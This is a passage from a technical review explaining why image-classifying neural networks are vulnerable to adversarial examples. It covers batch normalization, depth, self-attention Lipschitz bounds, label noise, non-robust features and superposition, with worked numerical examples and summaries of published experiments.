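Multiplying each unit's incoming weights and bias by 14 and dividing its outgoing weights by 14 turns one network into the other. The two can therefore represent the same functions, so the 6.7-point gap between them must come from where training starts and which weights it reaches.

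This may also explain why smooth functions are sensitive to weight decay. Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions worked well only when weight decay excluded the parameters of batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature before it reaches the activation function. Shrinking those parameters keeps a smooth unit's inputs close to zero, where its curve is nearly straight. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so shrinking its inputs doesn't make it straighter.

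The cause of SiLU's further 3.6 points on ImageNet is less certain. They could come from easier training or from the shape of the function the network learned, because Xie and colleagues separated the effect of the gradients from that of the finished network only for Parametric Softplus. All of these comparisons also measure robustness after adversarial training. They show that the choice of activation function can affect how far that training moves the boundary from the images, but not that ReLU puts the boundary so close to them in ordinary training.

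## Depth, normalization and attention

A deep network alternates linear layers with activation functions, and each linear layer can enlarge a change to the input. If each of 50 layers multiplies a small change by 1.2, the change becomes about 9,100 times larger. With a factor of 1.1 it becomes about 117 times larger, and with 0.9 it almost vanishes.

This happens only if the change leaves each layer in a direction that the next one stretches, as the product of layer norms assumes.

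### Random deep networks

The layers of a network with random weights are not systematically aligned. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates how steep such networks are. The networks it studies have d inputs, L hidden layers of equal width and one output. Their weights follow a version of He initialization, a common way to set starting weights for ReLU networks. ReLU removes about half of a random signal's squared length, and these weights restore it, so the signal keeps the same length on average from layer to layer.

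With no biases and very wide layers, the Lipschitz constant is, up to a constant factor and with high probability,

√(d · (1 + ln L))

Going from one hidden layer to 50 multiplies this by only 2.2. By contrast, the layer-product bound for 50 hidden layers includes the norms of 49 square matrices, each about 2.8, and their product is about 10²².

For an input of length √d, the output typically has a size of about √d. Dividing this by the Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed boundary distance of about 1 for one hidden layer and 0.45 for 50, up to a constant factor. Before training, then, going from one hidden layer to 50 reduces the guaranteed distance by only a little more than half.

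The theorem assumes a width of at least roughly d · L⁶ · (1 + ln L). If the unspecified constant is 1, a network with 3,072 inputs and 50 hidden layers would need over 200 trillion units per layer. Dirksen and colleagues also allow random biases whose distribution meets some conditions. With these biases, their upper bound grows as the square root of depth, whereas the previous best bound grew exponentially.

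Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study a network's average steepness instead of its maximum. They move an input to a random point within a distance ε and use the gradient to estimate the average change in the output. For a network with one output and a large number d of inputs, the estimate is about 0.8ε/√d times the average length of the gradient. Their main results cover "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

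For He initialization, their upper bound on this change, divided by ε, is proportional to

√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

Here L is the number of layers, m the width and o the number of outputs. The first term rises with width until m reaches L³/2, then falls. With ten layers, it peaks at a width of 500 and is negligible by 10,000. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra width first hurts robustness and then helps it, which could reconcile earlier theories that disagreed about width. But a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the networks become steeper.

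They also conclude that depth hurts robustness under He initialization but helps it exponentially under LeCun initialization, an older scheme with smaller weights. LeCun weights are He weights divided by √2. Their networks have no biases, so switching from He to LeCun weights in a 50-layer ReLU network divides every output by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so the apparent benefit of depth at initialization is only a change of scale.

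### Which layers matter in trained networks

If layers compound a change to the input, stopping it early should help most. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of convolutional networks on ordinary and adversarial images. They traced the networks' vulnerability to the early layers, which extract simple features, and found that retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust.

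Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow reached a similar conclusion in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* by adversarially training only part of a network at a time. Every layer of an adversarially trained network contributed to its robustness, but the earlier layers contributed more. Both results are consistent with compounding, but they would also be consistent with early layers responding to patterns that are easy to disturb.

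### Batch normalization

Most deep convolutional networks also contain layers that rescale the signal. Batch normalization, or batch norm, replaces the value h of a unit with

γ · (h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the unit's mean and variance over the current batch of images. The network learns γ and β, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. At test time, the network normally uses averages of μ and σ² saved from training, so the formula becomes a fixed linear rescaling. If σ is 0.1 and γ is 1, the layer multiplies any change in that unit by ten.

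Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared similar networks with and without batch norm. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and on images attacked with projected gradient descent. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

| Network and data | Ordinary, without batch norm | Ordinary, with batch norm | Attacked, without batch norm | Attacked, with batch norm |
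|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

Batch norm slightly improved ordinary accuracy in every case and made every network easier to fool. The accuracies under attack are high for ordinarily trained networks because the attacks were small. On CIFAR-10, the attacks were limited to 0.03 standard deviations of the pixel values, or about 2/255 of the brightness range.

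Galloway and colleagues say their tests are not a formal security evaluation, and a stronger attack might narrow the gaps. But batch norm also lowered accuracy under random noise on SVHN and CIFAR-10, by 5.5 to 11 points. Misleading gradients can't explain this drop, because random noise is generated without gradients. On ImageNet, the results under noise were mixed.

Batch norm may harm robustness by discarding information. It gives every unit the same mean and variance across a batch, which can erase differences in distance between inputs. In fully connected networks of up to about 25 layers, larger batches reduced robustness with batch norm but not without it.

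Their results also weaken the link between input dimension and fragility. When they replaced batch norm with weight decay, networks with more inputs were no longer easier to fool. Because they removed batch norm and added weight decay at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Depth had no consistent effect in these experiments. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without batch norm, accuracy under attack was 55.6% with 8 layers, 53.7% with 11 and 40.3% with 13. With batch norm, it was 40.6%, 43.8% and 28.5%, and adding more layers, up to 19, changed it little. But in fully connected networks on MNIST, robustness without batch norm increased with depth.

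Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also describe batch norm as raising accuracy but lowering robustness. An earlier version of their paper extends this to layer, group and instance normalization, which don't average over a batch of images. All of them made the network less linear around its inputs, so averaging over a batch is unlikely to be the whole cause.

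### Batch norm in adversarial training

During adversarial training, ordinary and altered images can have different means and variances inside the network. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) links batch norm's weakness to this difference. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2020) found on ImageNet that batch norm may prevent adversarial training from producing strong robustness. They also found that adversarial training benefits from much deeper networks than ordinary training does, with robustness improving up to 638 layers.

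*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* removes every batch-norm layer from adversarially trained networks. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet reached 74.06% accuracy on ordinary images, only 2 points below standard training. But in small convolutional networks, batch norm can stabilize adversarial training and raise both ordinary and robust accuracy.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took networks with ordinary CIFAR-10 training and adversarially trained only their batch-norm layers. This made the networks moderately robust. The same procedure produced negligible robustness in networks whose other weights were still random. Rescaling features learned in ordinary training can therefore move the boundary away from images, at least to some extent.

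In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zeise and Vlaar varied how they trained the batch-norm layers before and during adversarial training. They concluded that these layers have an effect on adversarial robustness far out of proportion to their size. The layers typically contain less than 0.2% of a network's parameters, according to Vlaar's post about the work (2025).

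### Exponential growth from normalization

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that batch norm can make a network exponentially steep even when its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect the signal without stretching it. The network in the proof has no activation function, and its simplified batch norm divides each unit's values by their overall length across the batch without first subtracting the mean. The paper shows that the result also holds with mean subtraction, and with ReLU.

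A small example shows where the steepness comes from. Suppose two units have nearly equal values u and v on almost every image. The next layer rotates this pair by about 41 degrees:

u′ = 0.755u + 0.655v

v′ = 0.755v − 0.655u

If u and v are both 1, the new values are 1.41 and 0.1. Normalization divides the first by 1.41 and the second by 0.1, so both are 1 again. Now let u = 1 and v = 1 + δ. After the same steps, the values are about 1 + 0.46δ and 1 + 7.55δ, so the difference between them has grown from δ to 7.1δ.

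Rotation nearly cancels what the two units have in common, and normalization then enlarges what is left. Ten such layers multiply the difference by about 320 million. At exactly 45 degrees, the common part would cancel completely, and without the constant c, a single layer could then amplify the remainder without limit.

The theorem applies this idea to a whole batch, written as a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each unit. If one column is a combination of the others, the matrix is rank-deficient. The proof compares two inputs:

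- X is barely full-rank. Its smallest singular value is √ε, where ε shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper.
- Y is the same matrix with that singular value set to zero, so it is rank-deficient and lies only √ε away from X.

The weights make X more balanced at each layer, until its columns are nearly perpendicular. Y stays rank-deficient, because neither multiplying by a weight matrix nor rescaling columns can increase its rank. A well-balanced matrix lies at least a fixed distance from every rank-deficient one, so the outputs end up far apart even though the inputs were nearly identical.

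The same construction also puts an input very close to a decision boundary. Soleymani and colleagues add a final linear layer whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The classifier gives Y a logit well away from zero, yet an exponentially small change turns Y into X and flips the label.

Exponential growth can still be slow. With two units, the constants in the proof guarantee growth of at most 6.7% per layer, or a slope of about 18 after 50 layers. Well-chosen weights can produce much faster growth, as the example shows.

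### From the worst case to typical networks

Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights and inputs to produce the growth. When they measured random pairs of nearby inputs instead, the ratio of output change to input change stayed nearly flat as depth increased, even at the 95th percentile. They also cite Meterez and others, who showed that with linear activations, gradients need not explode if the batch is suitably full-rank.

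Measurements on trained networks don't suggest runaway growth either. Khromov and Singh measured the slope of ResNet-18, which uses batch norm, at its ImageNet training images, and the steepest was about 280. That is steep, but many orders of magnitude below what ten layers of the example would produce.

The theorem also doesn't cover networks as they normally run at test time, with stored statistics. The proof divides by lengths computed from the current batch, so X and Y get different divisors. Stored statistics give every image the same divisors, and the rank argument then no longer proves that the outputs separate.

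Exponential growth is still possible with stored statistics. If the divisors in the example are fixed at 1.41 and 0.1, each layer still multiplies a small difference between u and v in a single image by 7.1. This requires the two units to agree almost always on the training images. The network is then steep in a direction in which the data barely vary, as in boundary tilting.

The steepness is also easier to detect at test time, because the divisors are fixed and we can fold them into the weights, which turns the batch-normalized network into an ordinary one. In the example, each combined layer has a norm of 10, so the steepness is now visible in each layer individually.

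### Noise that changes an image's rank

To test the rank explanation on images, Soleymani and colleagues treated each image as a matrix of pixels. Most images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 are close to low-rank in this sense. They added four kinds of noise with the same total energy:

- independent noise in every pixel
- one random pattern repeated across all rows
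- one random pattern repeated across all columns
- noise that changes only the image's singular values, and so creates no new row or column patterns

They tested a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all with batch norm. The singular-value noise did the least damage to accuracy and confidence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also trained matching networks without batch norm. The networks with batch norm often stayed accurate under weak noise and then failed abruptly as the noise grew, while the others usually declined more gradually.

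The experiments support the theorem only loosely, because they concern the rank of the pixel grid in one image, while the theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with images as rows and units as columns. A batch of low-rank images can easily be full-rank, and the reverse is also possible.

The results for row and column noise don't fit the explanation well either. Both kinds add a rank-one matrix and often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it, yet they harmed the networks much more than singular-value noise did. Singular-value noise also resembles the image and leaves a blank border blank, which could make it less harmful to any network. The comparison of networks with and without batch norm is more informative, but it used random noise, and resistance to random noise is weak evidence of how close the nearest decision boundary is.

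### Attention

Transformers process an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, which can represent pieces of text or patches of an image. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, usually after applying a linear map to them. To get the weights, the layer computes a score for each pair of tokens from their dot product and applies softmax to the scores.

Self-attention is continuous but, as mentioned earlier, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this, and two tokens that are single numbers are enough to see why. Let the first be t and the second R, and let the score be their plain product. The output for the first token is then

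(t · exp(t²) + R · exp(tR)) / (exp(t²) + exp(tR))

At t = 0, each token gets a weight of one half. The output is R/2, and its slope with respect to t is R²/4 + 1/2.

| R | Slope at t = 0 | Output at t = 0 | Output at t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 100 | 2,500.5 | 50 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | 250,000.5 | 500 | 999.95 |

A larger R makes the score, and so the weight, respond faster to t, and it also makes the same change in weight move the output further. The output is a smooth function of t for any fixed R, but no single constant limits its slope for every R.

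Kim and colleagues restored a finite constant by replacing the dot product with a score based on the distance between tokens and requiring two of the weight matrices to be equal. Limiting the size of the tokens also works, without changing the attention formula. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant is at most

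√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, A is the matrix that produces the scores, and V is the linear map applied to the tokens. In the two-token example with R = 100, this comes to about 52,000, roughly 20 times the slope in the table.

Real transformers limit R with layer normalization, which rescales each token using the mean and standard deviation of its own entries, so the maximum token length depends only on the network's parameters. But layer normalization can be steep too, because unlike batch norm, it computes its divisor from the current input even at test time. A token whose entries are nearly equal gets a tiny divisor, which amplifies small changes to the token. A small constant in the denominator keeps this amplification finite.

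Castin and colleagues measured slopes in single attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on passages of up to 100 tokens. On real text, the slope usually grew as about the fourth root of the passage's length, so a passage 16 times as long made the layer about twice as steep. On inputs built to be difficult, the slope grew as the square root, so the same increase in length would make the layer four times as steep. In the trained version of GPT-2, however, the slope could grow even faster than the square root on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger tokens after layer normalization.

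### Comparing architectures

These measurements cover one layer at a time and leave out both the compounding across layers and the logit gap, so they don't show whether transformers are easier to fool than convolutional networks. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of network on the same images with the same recipe, then attacking both equally hard.

Even among convolutional networks, neither depth nor batch norm predicts which networks are more robust. Galloway and colleagues attacked several publicly available ImageNet networks. AlexNet, with 8 layers and no batch norm, kept a top-five accuracy of 39.1%. DenseNet-121, with 121 layers and batch norm, kept 34.8%, while the 19-layer VGG with batch norm kept 24.5%. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate of the three on ordinary images, narrowly ahead of VGG. These networks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the results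 show that a much deeper network does not necessarily have a decision boundary closer to photographs.

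## What the training data and learned features contribute

Training data can make a network steep if some labels are wrong and the network fits them. The data can also contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse, and relying on these patterns can bring the decision boundary closer to images. The way a network stores the patterns it has learned may be a third cause.

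### Noisy labels and network size

A labelling mistake can give two very similar images different labels, and a network needs a steep slope to fit both. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network that fits noise across a whole dataset must be steep unless it has a very large number of parameters.

Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of parameters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

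- The labels contain noise, so nobody could predict them exactly from the inputs. The average variance of the label at a given input is σ².
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier. Here it means that a function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The inputs may also be a mixture of several groups that each have this property.
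- The output changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, and the parameters grow at most polynomially with n and d.

With high probability, every such network whose mean squared error on the training set is at least ε below σ² then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The proof starts with one function of slope at most L and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't be close to 1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function comes close to it on a random input is only about exp(−d/L²). The probability that the function fits all n labels is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent, in effect, about exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least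 about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors.

For example, if a network exactly fits random labels on 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, each scaled to length 1, then σ and ε are both 1.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 153.6 million (one per pixel value in the training set) | 1 |

If the slope were the same everywhere, the smallest network's boundary would be at most 1/55 of an image's length from each image, which is about the size of real adversarial changes. For a network with 10 million parameters, the distance could be about a quarter of an image's length.

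These figures show how the bound scales, but the proven bound is much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates it with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. Even without the logarithm, this factor lowers the guaranteed slope for the smallest network from 55 to 0.11. Any function that fits opposite labels on two random images of length 1 needs a slope of about 1.4, because the images are about 1.4 apart. With one parameter per image, the theorem guarantees a steeper slope than that only if each image has over 520,000 inputs.

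Bubeck and Sellke also show that the formula can't be improved much. Random high-dimensional images are so far apart that a function can have a separate, gently sloping bump at each one, whose height equals the image's label. Storing the centres of the bumps takes about nd parameters. Yang and colleagues proved that robust classifiers exist by using a nearest-image classifier, which also has to store every image.

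### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that the average squared slope can still be exponentially small. The steep places could therefore lie far from most images. The theorem also doesn't locate the decision boundary or guarantee that a larger network will be smoother. It assumes noisy labels, since without noise a smooth function might fit every label. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the other two assumptions but keeps the one about noise.

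For real data, Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the errors of a good ordinary classifier as the noise, which would be a few percent on MNIST. In a comparison they call highly speculative, they estimate that MNIST images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, so a smooth fit would need about one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and others, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had.

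The theorem's conclusion also need not hold if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that Rice and others had already found early stopping useful in adversarial training.

### Slope, width and shuffled labels

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and measured their slope. The slope rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training images, then fell. The loss on test images followed a similar pattern, known as double descent. The slope also rose and then fell in fully connected networks and vision transformers, and with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

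A network barely large enough to fit its data has few ways to do so, while a wider one has many, including smoother ones. The decline agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's formula, in which the required slope falls as the number of parameters, p, grows. But the formula gives only the minimum slope, so it doesn't explain why training finds the smoother solutions.

To test the effect of noise, Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10. At a fixed width, the slope first rose with the share of shuffled labels, then fell once there was too much noise for the network to memorize. A network that can't memorize random labels at all does best by giving every image the same output, which makes its slope zero. Heavily overparameterized networks fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller networks.

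Noise can therefore make a network steeper, but it isn't necessary for adversarial examples, because networks trained on the original labels have them too. Adding parameters has not made ordinary networks robust. Khromov and Singh again measured slopes without logit gaps, so their results don't show how far noise moves the boundary.

### Predictive but fragile features

Correct labels can also bring the boundary close. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the most harmful change an attacker is allowed to make. They call a useful feature non-robust if the correlation does not survive that change.

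An example with two directions shows why an accurate classifier would rely heavily on a direction in which the classes differ only slightly. The noise is Gaussian and independent in the two directions. In the first, class A has an average of 1 and class B an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by class A's average divided by the variance, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40.

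| Weights | Accuracy | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 1 |
| 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 0.125 |

The second classifier gains over 14 points of accuracy, and its boundary is eight times closer. The extra weight improves accuracy here, unlike in the earlier boundary-tilting example, so training only for accuracy favors using it.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes of this kind and prove that adversarial training fits the classifier as if the data were noisier than they are, in a way that reduces its reliance on directions with little variance. Adding 1 to both variances in the example changes the best weights to 0.5 and 0.1, returns the boundary distance to about 1, and lowers accuracy to 84.6%.

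### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The Gaussian example shows that fragile features could cause adversarial examples, but not that photographs contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each image, they chose a target class, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, the changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

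They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. In one version, they chose the target classes at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog was labeled "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
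| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that learned from visible shapes in the next-class version would call real cats "deer" and score close to zero. The second network must therefore have learned mainly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also held for unaltered photographs. If adversarial changes only exploited random flaws in the first network, the second network could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

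### Objections

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several researchers' comments on these experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argues that a change towards "cat" may contain faint traces of robust features. He estimates that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the version with random targets. This objection applies less to the next-class version, because the robust features in each image favour a wrong answer.

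Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructs adversarial examples that don't come from any property of the data. They don't transfer between networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify real images, which shows that they don't contain predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues found that some adversarial changes do contain such features, but they accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Neither experiment measures what share of adversarial examples contain predictive features.

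*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful beyond networks trained with labels, the kind from which Ilyas and colleagues extracted them. A pattern that one such network uses may be easy for a similar network to learn but of little use to any other kind of system.

### A training set that teaches robustness

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove fragile features from the data. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and recorded its last hidden layer's response to each training image. Then they adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen image until that layer responded in nearly the same way. They gave the result the first image's label. Features that this network ignored came from the random image, so they no longer predicted the label.

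Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust network. The control used the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on real test images under attacks of two sizes, measured by Euclidean length.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
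| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the partly robust network's accuracy by at most two points. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images probably did not merely encode the robust network's weights.

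The experiment shows that ordinary training doesn't always put the boundary extremely close to images, and that changing the data can move it. But the robustness originally came from adversarial training, and most of it disappeared at the larger attack size. It is also unclear whether the robust network's features are better because each one is less fragile or because the network combines them differently.

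### How overlapping features interfere

The features in a network's hidden layers are often directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, the direction for "fur" is (1, 0), and the direction for "wheels" is (0.6, 0.8). The next layer measures fur by how far the hidden vector extends along the fur direction. If an attacker raises "wheels" by 0.5, the vector changes by (0.3, 0.4), and the fur reading goes up by 0.3 even though the image contains no more fur.

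Two features in two dimensions can avoid overlap by being perpendicular, but three cannot. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes some overlap unavoidable. Networks can tolerate this because most images activate only a few features. If the overlaps are also small, the interference stays small, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove it.

An attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 raises the reading for fur by 0.5. Many small contributions add up, as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. These contributions exist partly because superposition makes features overlap.

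However, overlap adds little sensitivity in a single layer with evenly packed features. If k features of equal length share m dimensions as evenly as possible, a change of Euclidean length 1 in the features can alter the reading of any one of them by at most √(k/m). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this limit is 2.2, compared with 1 if the features didn't overlap. A limit of 100 would require 10,000 features per dimension. Superposition can therefore explain very large effects only if the packing is uneven or several layers are involved. Gorton and Lewis argue that false activations in one layer let an attacker exploit interference in the next.

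### Toy networks and ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes fragility, using small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Elhage and others had introduced networks of this kind in 2022 and suggested a link to adversarial examples. When most features are zero on most inputs, such a network learns to store more than 20 of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of active features from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with input changes a tenth as long as the average input.

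The networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to disrupt. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks of the kind that Elhage and others had used. The one exception was that a network became temporarily more robust when it stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the reading for the other below zero, and ReLU then sets it to zero.

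Adversarial training had the reverse effect and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of directions chosen from a large set. The activity was easier to rebuild in networks that had gone through stronger adversarial training. Attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

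Gorton and Lewis take the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a network that responds to fewer aspects of an image might also have simpler activity, which would be easier to reconstruct even if interference didn't make the original network fragile. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of its fragility superposition causes.

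### Predicting attacks from interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave a network inputs that each count as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Anyone can recalculate the correct answer after a change to the inputs, so it is clear whether the change is adversarial or has really altered the class.

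The network first compresses its input x into a few hidden dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix W, then compares the result with a direction w for each class. To turn class j into class k with the shortest change, an attacker should change the input in the direction

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Evidence for an unrelated class also changes if its direction overlaps with w_k − w_j. Multi-step attacks moved inputs in nearly the direction given by the formula, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, which the attack follows anyway.

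The stronger evidence comes from changing the number of hidden dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as classes were added. In this task, compressing more classes into fewer dimensions is enough to create adversarial examples.

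Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class logits. Attacks that turned a truck into a car also changed the logits of other classes, such as horse and ship. The table gives the correlation between these changes and the overlap between class directions, excluding the original and target classes. The column headings give the width of the narrow layer divided by the number of classes.

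| Dataset | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The narrowest CIFAR-10 layer has only two dimensions, so almost any movement towards one class must affect others predictably. This layer also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The correlations describe which classes an attack affects, not how small a change can fool the network.

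Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. As they increased weight decay in a CIFAR-10 transformer, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in its last hidden layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between classes can therefore matter even in a layer that looks wide enough. But in the networks with little compression, overlap explained little of the attacks' structure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

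### Whether robust networks simply keep fewer features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests instead that adversarial training may cause a network to discard fragile features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. Discarding them would make the network robust and, as a by-product, reduce superposition.

Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 of the features 30 times as large as the other 70. The 30 strong features served as the robust ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, a network trained without adversarial examples kept all 100, so lack of space can't explain why the weak features were dropped.

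The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design made it almost unavoidable. At the highest sparsity level, the attacks were about 0.9 long, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could completely overwrite any weak feature, so trying to reconstruct one was of little use. The network also had no classes to predict, so "non-robust" here described a feature's small size rather than its ability to predict a label.

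*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features a network effectively uses from the activity of sparse autoencoders, and finds that adversarial training doesn't always reduce it. The number can increase when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, but it falls when the task is harder. Networks can therefore become robust without keeping fewer features, which is evidence against any account in which dropping features or reducing superposition is the only route to robustness.

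The toy experiments still support a causal effect of superposition, because Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of compression directly and saw robustness change. Elimadi's result mainly weakens the reverse argument, that if adversarial training lowers superposition, superposition must have made the network fragile.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Label noise is a poor explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the 2013 experiments, they transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The two halves contain different labelling mistakes, so fitting those mistakes should bend the networks' decision boundaries in different ways.

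Fragile features explain transfer more naturally, because two samples of the same kind of data contain the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the next-class version of the mislabelled-looking images, built against a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on real images. The architectures with higher accuracy were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary data. With only five architectures, other differences between them could have produced the pattern.

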